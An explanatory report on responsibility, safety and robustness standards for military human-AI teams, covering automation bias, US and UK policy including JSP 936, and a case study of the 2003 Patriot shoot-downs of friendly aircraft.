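# Responsibility, safety and robustness standards for human-AI teams in military use

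## What a military human-AI team is and what is required of it

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to do a shared task. Armed forces increasingly use such teams to search surveillance footage, identify targets, plan operations and assess the harm an attack may do to civilians. Defence authorities in the United States, Britain and Europe have written rules for this work. Many of their requirements fall into three groups: someone must answer for the team's decisions, the risk of unintended harm must stay acceptable, and the team must keep working when conditions worsen.

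### An analyst and a vehicle detector

An analyst in a military human-AI team might, for example, watch drone video of a road. Software trained on labelled images draws a box round anything it classes as a military vehicle and displays a confidence score beside the box. The analyst accepts or rejects each box and sends the accepted ones to a commander, who may order an attack. The software gets through more footage than a person could, while the analyst knows things the footage does not show, such as that farmers in this district drive old army trucks.

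The software's *delegated authority* is what it may do without a person's further approval. Here, it may only draw boxes. The analyst's *cognitive load* is the mental work the task demands of her at a given moment, and it rises when boxes arrive faster than she can check them. *Shared situation awareness* is the degree to which the team members have the same correct picture of what is happening. For software, that picture is its stored data about what is where. If the detector has logged one truck twice and the analyst reports two trucks, they share an incorrect picture.

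Trust here means roughly a person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job, as described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Trust is *calibrated* when the analyst relies on the detector as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants, so she checks its output lightly on a clear day and closely in a dust storm. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even against other evidence. An analyst shows this bias if she sees children climb down from a truck and still accepts the detector's box because the score is 97 per cent. She can also make the opposite error and reject good output because a mistake by the detector embarrassed her last week.

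Researchers also use the phrase "human-AI team" for other arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) of the University of York sorted 54 experiments by how the members' work depends on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. The largest group, with 18 studies, is the "AI Assistant", in which the software goes first and the person goes second and makes every final decision. The drone analyst belongs in this group. The next largest, with 11 studies, has three or more members who do different jobs at the same time and share the lead. In one of those experiments, two people served as pilot and photographer on simulated reconnaissance flights, with an AI system as navigator. The three smaller groups cover pairs that pass work back and forth, and pairs or larger teams in which people and AI do the same job, often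 in video games. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about one type is unlikely to carry over to a type with different features. Only seven of the papers dealt with aviation, military or space tasks, which limits what military planners can borrow from them.

### How one product changes roles

The same detector could be given much more authority. As a *decision aid*, it informs a person, who then acts. As a *supervised system*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the detector might steer a munition towards a flagged truck while the analyst has ten seconds to call it off. As an *autonomous system*, it acts without anyone approving or watching each action. Military writers often describe a person who must approve each action as "in the loop" and a person who only supervises as "on the loop".

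American policy classifies weapons a little differently, under the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the White House told the Pentagon to update in mid-2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported, and the category includes weapons that an operator supervises. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Neither definition depends on whether a weapon uses AI. Schraagen points out in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships at short range, count as autonomous under this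 definition and do not need AI to work.

A product's category depends on orders and procedures as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril that can complete a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which makes it a supervised system. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must approve or abort each engagement, so in practice it runs as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of procedure may be enough to make it a supervised system again.

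Such a change is at least under discussion. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a June 2026 Bloomberg report, describes a revised American targeting doctrine in which AI would start actions under human monitoring. At present, a person starts them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require it.

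This matters when assessing a team, because an assessor who tested the detector as a decision aid has learned rather little about it in the supervised role, where the analyst has seconds to react and her silence counts as consent.

### Responsibility, safety and robustness

*Responsibility* concerns who must make a decision, answer for it and be able to explain it. The duty can be moral, legal or organisational, and each kind can fall to a different person. For example, the commander who orders a strike may bear a legal duty, while the official who accepted a poorly tested detector may bear an organisational one. This differs from "responsible AI", which Schraagen uses to mean a way of designing, developing and using AI that builds in principles such as lawfulness, traceability, reliability and the reduction of bias. A ministry can have a responsible AI programme and still be unable to name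 the person who answers for a particular strike.

*Safety* means keeping the risk of unintended death, injury or damage at a level that a named authority has accepted. Some risk may remain, but even a low risk fails this test if nobody with the authority to accept it has done so.

*Robustness* means continuing to perform acceptably when conditions change, data are poor or an enemy interferes. Schraagen notes that small alterations to a picture can fool a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition, and that a model built on past data may fail once conditions no longer resemble those data. For example, a detector trained on summer footage might fail when snow falls, or when an enemy paints a tarpaulin to confuse it.

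A team can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If a named officer reviews every accepted box and a log records the reasons, the team meets the responsibility requirement. It is still unsafe if the detector confuses buses with troop carriers and the officer cannot see the difference at that resolution. A second team may be safe because its analyst rejects every box with a score below 99 per cent, so few bystanders come to harm. But it is not robust if dust lowers all the scores and the team reports nothing for a week. A third team might find the right trucks in any weather but fail on responsibility because nobody can reconstruct afterwards who accepted which box.

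*Assurance* is reviewable evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements. For a human-AI team, the difficulty is deciding what the evidence should be about.

### The view from outside and the view from inside

The *external view* judges the team as a single unit by its inputs, outputs and results, such as hours of video in, vehicles correctly reported, false alarms and minutes per report. The *internal view* examines the information, trust, workload and authority that pass between the members. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, complain that military research often takes the external view, treating the team as one collective agent. This is also common well beyond military research. Hughes and Habli discarded 111 of the 252 papers on human-AI teaming they had at one stage, because those papers used the term only for the performance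 of a combined system and gave no further information about the set-up.

Judging a team from outside, by its results, has several advantages. The commander and the people on the road care about results. An assessor can count them without reading the software's code or knowing what the analyst was thinking, and can use one scale for very different teams. But a total does not show why the team performed as it did, so the assessor cannot tell from it whether that performance will last.

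In a hypothetical example, two analysts use the same detector on the same 1,000 clips. In clear weather, the detector alone classifies 950 clips correctly. The first analyst accepts every answer, so her team also gets 950 right. The second analyst checks every answer. He corrects 30 of the detector's 50 errors but overturns 30 correct answers, so his team gets 950 right as well. In dust, the detector alone gets only 700 right. If the second analyst still corrects three in five errors and overturns correct answers at the same rate as before, he corrects 180 clips and overturns about 22 correct answers.

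| Correct clips out of 1,000 | Detector alone | Analyst who accepts everything | Analyst who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Dust | 700 | 700 | 858 |

An assessor could not distinguish the two teams by their clear-weather totals, but she could have done so by counting how often each analyst overruled the detector, which was never in the first team and 60 times in the second. She would also need to check whether the second analyst remains accurate in dust, since assuming so is generous. Running the test in dust would also have revealed the difference, from the teams' results alone. But she can only test conditions that she thinks of and can stage. For other conditions, she needs to know what the analyst does when the detector is wrong.

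The internal view also has weaknesses. According to CSET, trust can be abstract, subjective and hard to measure, and an analyst's answers to a questionnaire may not match what she does at the screen. A better relationship within the team also does not guarantee better results. Maathuis and Cools cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning could improve people's understanding of their robot partner without necessarily improving the team's performance. An assessor who measured only that understanding could have overestimated the team's improvement.

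American weapons policy has some room for both views. A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a weapon system to have demonstrated appropriate performance under realistic conditions, which is an external test. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the same directive lists faulty interaction between human and machine as a possible cause of failure. An assessor can trace such a failure only by looking inside the team.

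### Four kinds of rule

The rules for such teams differ in force, and official documents do not always make the difference obvious.

*Law* binds states, and criminal law also binds individuals, whatever equipment they use. An *ethical principle* states an aim. NATO's principles for the use of AI, for example, include traceability, reliability and governability. Schraagen reports the common criticism that such lists are too abstract to be practical, but defends them as a starting point. A *binding directive* is an order within one organisation. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the Pentagon and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Schraagen notes that the Pentagon prefers this phrase to "meaningful human control", which many people worried about autonomous weapons demand. A *technical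 standard* sets out how engineers should do and record a piece of work, such as listing and ranking hazards. It usually binds a supplier only once a contract or regulation invokes it.

Readers can easily mistake the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, from 2021, for a department instruction. Alissa Czyz directed a review of AI projects for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she said the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that its staff should carry them out.

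The drone analyst's detector does not select targets or fire weapons, so it may fall outside Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive treats AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. The law of armed conflict clearly applies, because it governs the attack regardless of how the commander came to order it.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rule of *distinction* allows direct attacks only on combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The aid organisation Diakonia explains that the rule binds all states because it is part of customary law, and that a direct attack on civilians is a war crime.

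*Proportionality* protects civilians when the target itself is lawful. The rule prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, the judgement should rest on an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when they planned the attack, not on hindsight.

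Some civilian deaths are therefore lawful. The ICRC's two conditions are that the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. Both depend on what people knew and did before the attack, and in a human-AI team much of what a commander knows began as a box that a detector drew on an analyst's screen. If the analyst passed the box on without checking it, the commander has only the detector's output, but the report carries the analyst's name and looks the same as one the analyst had checked.

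### The quarrel over "teammate"

Hughes and Habli are uneasy about the term "human-AI teaming". Its definitions come from the psychology of all-human teams, so they require people to consider a computer as if it were a person. They observe that a generous reading of these definitions could also include a vehicle, an automatic light or a calculator. In the AI Assistant type, the person could do the whole task alone and keeps the final decision, and they find it hard to say what makes the software more than a tool. A stricter definition, which required the AI to be uniquely capable and people to perceive it as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies.

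The definition of a team has practical consequences in military use. Unlike a human teammate, the detector cannot refuse an order or stand trial. An analyst who thinks of it as a colleague may give it the benefit of the doubt she would give a person, which is one plausible route to automation bias. The word "team" can also obscure who is responsible for a death. If "the team" misidentified the bus, each member can blame someone else. Hughes and Habli link clear definitions to this problem of "many hands", and to "responsibility gaps", in which harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it.

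People who keep the term reply that "tool" is misleading too. According to CSET, the American military wants intelligent machines to be "trusted partners" to their operators as well as tools, partly so that human judgement can offset the risks of unchecked machine autonomy. CSET calls human-machine teaming a relationship, and finds that defence research has focused more on building trust into the system, through features such as transparency and reliability, than on the people and how they and the machine affect each other. Maathuis and Cools want designers to see AI as an adaptive teammate whose competence and limits change along with those of its human partner, not as a replacement for that partner. This could make a considerable difference in practice, since an analyst might get joint training with a new teammate and a record of when it tends to fail, but only a manual for a new tool.

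The reply seems right about design. The two analysts in the dust had the same software and differed only in how they worked with it, so a word that draws attention to the working relationship is useful. The objection is stronger on responsibility, where it remains unanswered. The Pentagon's directive places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, however autonomous it is.

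## The Patriot shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and killed all three men aboard. In the same weeks, Patriot had an almost perfect record against Iraqi ballistic missiles, so an assessor's verdict on the teams would have depended on which results she counted.

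Patriot's rule-based software compared each object on the radar with criteria that engineers had written, whereas the vehicle detector described earlier was a machine-learning model trained on labelled images. This difference limits the comparison somewhat, because the Army could read and tighten Patriot's criteria, and a neural network has no such list. But the work was divided much as it is in a modern human-AI team, with a machine classifying what it detected and people having very little time to accept or stop what followed.

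### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot crew sits in a van and watches symbols on a screen. The computer classifies each radar track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and displays the corresponding symbol. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

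This description comes from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shoot-downs. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated in lower, more crowded airspace, where the computer was much more likely to misclassify an object. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using the automatic mode. It changed that guidance during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

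In 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. Friendly aircraft carried an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which replies automatically to a radio query. IFF Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1 is a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

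### The Tornado

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into what happened next.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The aircraft had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members instantly, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

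The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. The airmen had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder but did not know they needed it.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure seems better supported because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. However, the two figures may be measured from different moments.

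The inquiry found that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Battalion headquarters might also have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

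### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shoot-down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriot missiles had been one of the main concerns in his last e-mail home. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery identified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The reports made everyone more confident, according to the U.S. Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles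 Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

Accounts differ on whether the launch was ordered. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. An unofficial copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives some support to Hawley. It quotes Central Command's summary, according to which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

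It is also unclear what the computer was tracking. Central Command's summary describes a misidentified aircraft but does not explain the error. Hawley writes that there was no object, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor's own seeker found White's aircraft. The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes of such incidents, so this reconstruction is less certain than that of the Tornado shoot-down.

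An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. If that is right, the director had very little time to recognise the mistake and act. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

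### Nine out of nine and two out of eleven

An outside assessor who judged Patriot by its assigned job would have rated it excellent. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue*, for a Texas television station, that the Army praised the system for hitting nine out of nine.

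Hawley's 2007 study counted all 11 engagements by American Patriot units, including the two that hit friendly aircraft.

| What the assessor counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successes against ballistic missiles | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Confirmed and probable successes | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Engagements that hit friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shoot-down | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% |

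Other counts from the time differ. In the NBC report, Central Command officials credit Patriot with at least 10 of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said Patriot destroyed nine missiles and batteries ignored six more because of where they would land. The Defense Science Board's count of nine is safer to use because its task force studied the question for ten months and explained what it counted as a success.

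The last two rows of the table describe the same two mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged, so even a very rare error could account for a large share of the shots. A field test with a few dozen friendly flights would probably have missed an error that occurred once in 20,000 flights. The 18 per cent is a rough figure because it is based on only 11 events. With one fewer shoot-down, it would have been 10 per cent.

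Friendly-fire deaths are also results, so an external assessor could have counted them, but she would not have known from the count whether to replace the transponders, rewrite the criteria or retrain the crews. Several operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Hawley reports that the Army assumed operators would make up for this but never tested whether they could.

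### What went wrong between crew and machine

The crews trusted the computer without knowing when it was likely to be wrong. Their training and procedures did not include the findings about misclassification, and the Army let them keep believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They were prone to automation bias, but the Army had taught them to behave that way, and Hawley warns against putting much of the blame on them.

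An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and objected to giving such a lethal system to "crews trained to such a limited standard". The British inquiry said that crews had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. The Army judged crews by how well they performed the drills, so a crew could pass its evaluation and still be poorly prepared to question a symbol on the screen. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and at battalion level.

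Poor communications contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board saw this as a wider problem and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. But better links would not necessarily have saved White. In his case the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and each took the others' reports as confirmation of the same mistaken picture. An assessor who checked only whether messages got through would have found no problem.

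Crews also found it hard to use their power to stop a launch. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Long quiet periods made it hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

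The standby rule gave commanders a chance to review an engagement, but only by preventing all launches. As soon as someone lifted it, the system returned to automatic mode. The British inquiry into the Tornado shoot-down describes a Patriot crew that decided to fire, whereas if Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire on the F/A-18.

### Was the equipment to blame?

Central Command blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On this view, better training would have made little difference, because the crew saw a missile symbol, received no IFF reply and had permission to fire.

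The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. It also found the computer's criteria far too broad, because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known Iraqi threat. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

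The inquiry's findings suggest that the loss of the Tornado was not inevitable, because the computer would probably have corrected itself if the Patriot crew had waited. The transponder fault was necessary for the shoot-down but probably not sufficient. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the transponder among several contributory factors (Caplin, 2004).

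But if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the crew. They could have judged that risk better if they had known how often the computer raised false alarms and which threats to expect in Iraq. That information had to come from the people who designed the system and the training.

The transponder explanation is even weaker for the F/A-18. If the track was false, the computer was not following White's aircraft, and a working transponder on it might not have removed the track. Faulty equipment still started the chain of events by interfering with the radar. But the launch also required the batteries to be in automatic mode and the director to give an order whose effect he did not intend.

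In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software that was meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The test shows that this round of software fixes was not enough, but it cannot cleanly separate the two explanations, because the soldiers were badly trained and the equipment still dropped tracks and lost network connections.

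### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including further research into the Tornado's transponder and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should have an IFF check after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying these out.

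The quickest change on the American side came after the second shoot-down, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot crews did not fire again in the campaign. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, Hawley writes, and it was luck that no more came. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

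The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that soldiers should make the final decision, but doubts that people can reliably supervise a fast automated system. He also thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary when many missiles arrive at once, since a crew that trusted the computer too little could be overwhelmed. The recommendation for more human control is therefore difficult to carry out, because the crew may lack the time and knowledge to use that control in a heavy attack.

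The Army changed its command arrangements to add oversight of firing decisions, which had been left to two people in a van. The 2006 test included a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, similar in concept to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, which also rely on highly automated air defences.

The Navy's experience suggests that a larger command team is not enough to prevent mistaken shoot-downs. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley never found that accident mentioned in the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes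 of chaos*, found that key systems had been failing for weeks before the incident.

Progress on Patriot training was slower. By 2017, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised handling incidents like those in Iraq and learned how to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, the Army had not adopted the new training methods specialists recommended, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

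Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticized how crews learned to trust the system, and their findings did not depend on his warning being right.

Progress was slow partly because of how the Army handled test results. When a test exposed faulty equipment, the programme manager had to produce a repair plan, and an independent evaluator monitored it. But after the 2006 test exposed poor training, the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible.

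## The British directive on dependable AI

A British project must now address equipment and training together under one directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which has a chapter on human/AI teams. Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the binding rules, and Part 2 contains guidance.

The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. Version 1.1, from November 2024, still appears to be in force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites it as the British standard, and *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats JSP 936 as the ministry's current AI directive.

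### What "must" and "should" mean

The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as possible. For example, a project must have separate data for training and verifying a model, and should collect the verification data separately where possible. A team training a model to detect objects in drone footage could therefore meet the compulsory requirement by splitting one batch of footage in two, although it would then be verifying the model on footage from the same flights used to train it.

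Staff may tailor even a "must" requirement if a project cannot comply with it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The directive binds the ministry's staff, but suppliers have to follow it only as far as their contracts require.

### The five principles

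The directive builds on five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The ministry says that staff will almost always have to balance these principles against each other, and that what counts as good enough will vary by use.

*Human centricity* requires the project to identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess its effects on them. For the drone-video detector, these people include the analyst and the farmers who drive old army trucks. The assessment must cover every mode of operation, so the project needs a new analysis if software that draws boxes is later used to steer a munition.

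*Responsibility* means that people remain accountable for what the system does. The project must state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable in each agreed use, and must review both if the use changes. People other than the operator also answer for the outcome, and someone must be responsible for matters such as whether the training data are correct.

*Understanding* means that each group knows enough about the system to do its part. The ministry concedes that it can be impossible to explain a machine-learning model's individual decisions in terms a person can follow. It concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems" and relies on testing to establish both. This is close to the external view, which makes sense for an official deciding whether to buy the detector. But an analyst has to judge one box at a time, and an overall error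 rate gives her little help with the truck on her screen.

*Bias and harm mitigation* requires analysing the data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias. A detector might be biased because its training images came from countries where only soldiers drive a certain type of truck. The detailed duties under this principle do not mention automation bias, a separate problem that lies in how an analyst treats the output.

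*Reliability* covers correct operation, security and robustness. The directive defines robustness as the AI's ability to handle inputs outside its intended design and respond appropriately. This is narrower than team robustness. A detector that displays "no reliable result" whenever it snows might well meet this definition, even though its team then has nothing to report.

### Meaningful human control

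British policy is based on "meaningful human control", a phrase the Pentagon avoids. The ministry says people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement" at every stage of a system's life, but it does not specify what that involvement must be. Approving each attack would presumably qualify, but so might setting limits in advance on where, when and against what a weapon may act.

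The ministry links control closely to accountability. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* rules out delegating accountability for military effects to a machine. But a person can be accountable for something they had almost no chance to control. A British project could name an accountable officer for every launch and still give that officer as little time to intervene as the Patriot tactical director seems to have had.

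### The chapter on human/AI teams

In the chapter, a team includes the people who train, support and maintain the system as well as its operator. The ministry expects these teams to grow and become linked across defence.

Most of the compulsory duties come under *human-centred design*, a method that bases a system's design on users' needs and on research into human factors, meaning how people perceive, decide and make mistakes at work. A project must use the method from design through to in-service updates. It must identify the users and their characteristics, turn their needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve them in development and testing, including after any retraining of the AI. "Users" here includes maintainers and people the system affects.

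The acceptance criteria could be a strong test of how the people and AI in a team work together, but the directive lets each project decide what the criteria require. A project might require analysts to reject at least 60 per cent of the detector's false detections in dusty conditions, and send the screen design back if they could not. It could also require only that analysts find the screen easy to read.

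Military equipment projects must also follow the ministry's existing human factors process, set out in JSP 912. According to a footnote, neither JSP 912 nor its supporting standard and technical guides specifically address AI. Staff must therefore work out for themselves how the process applies to a machine whose behaviour may change after retraining.

The chapter's most demanding requirement is that the project analyse which functions fall to people and which to the AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also explain how people contribute to safety, performance and resilience, and how the design helps them to do so. If the project relies on the analyst to catch the detector's mistakes, a serious analysis would have to assess whether she has time to do so.

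The rules on personnel are weaker. A project should consider its effects on the workforce from the start, including how many people it needs, where they work, what skills they require and whether their jobs become safer or more dangerous. The ministry expects AI to augment people rather than replace them. Still, a unit whose analysts can each cover three times as much footage may be tempted to keep fewer of them, and could then struggle to return to manual work when the detector fails.

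The part on training comes closest to addressing what went wrong with Patriot. The ministry writes that users need to understand the system's behaviour and limits to calibrate their trust under different conditions. Training has to include unusual cases that put the team under stress and force it back to older ways of working. The ministry calls such training "critical" and "essential", but the directive defines neither word. In the terms it does define, the directive says only that an analysis of training needs *should* cover calibrated trust. A separate rule says that staff must receive appropriate training and supervision until they are competent, but it does not mention trust.

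The chapter also recommends considering collaborative training, in which people and AI learn from each other's behaviour. If two analysts each spend a month correcting a copy of the same detector, the copies might end up behaving differently. The project must then assure each team's overall behaviour case by case.

Under the directive, if an AI system advises an operator, staff should also identify her other sources of information, to understand how much the AI influences her decisions. Any product made with AI must be labelled as such. From the label, a commander would know that a detector had contributed to the analyst's report, but not whether the analyst had checked the boxes it drew.

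| Duty | Force | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse how people and AI divide the work | Must | Relations inside the team |
| State where people exercise control and who is accountable | Must | Relations inside the team |
| Involve users in design and testing | Must | Both |
| Identify how much the AI influences an operator | Should | Relations inside the team |
| Cover calibrated trust in the analysis of training needs | Should | Relations inside the team |
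| Assure the team's overall behaviour | Must, if people and AI learn from each other | The team as a unit |
| Test the AI within and beyond its intended conditions | Must | The system |
| Monitor the AI's performance in use | Must | The system |

The directive therefore makes some of the internal view compulsory, mainly the parts on authority and the division of work. Its provisions on trust are mostly recommendations. No rule expressly requires a project to count how often analysts overrule the detector, the figure that distinguished the two analysts in the earlier example.

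### Taking the drone detector through the process

The directive clearly covers the detector, since it lists object-detection software for surveillance as an example. Suppose the Army wants the detector to help analysts find vehicles that a commander may attack.

The project must start with legal advice and an ethical risk assessment, and repeat the assessment if a material change alters the risk. A set of ethics cards made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, illustrates the questions. For one card, *The UK's AI Principles*, staff describe how the system might fail, whom a failure would affect, how people could misuse the system and what might happen without it. The full toolkit is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, another page from the same project. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how staff arrive at a rating.

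The rating combines likelihood and impact on a five-step scale from minor to critical, and determines who must approve the project. If the ethical risk is high enough, the project must also go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team. "AI in kinetic effects", meaning its use in physical attacks, merits special attention. The directive does not define "kinetic effects" precisely enough to show whether the term covers a detector that only draws boxes for a strike.

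The level of approval depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. The analyst is one of the detector's safeguards. In the earlier dust example, the analyst who checked the detector's output cut the errors from 300 to 142. A project that assumed such checking would base its risk rating on 142 errors. If its analysts accepted everything, there would actually be 300 errors, and too junior an official might have made the approval decision. The U.S. Army made much the same untested assumption about Patriot operators. A British project could avoid this mistake by testing its analysts before counting them as a safeguard, but the directive does not expressly require it.

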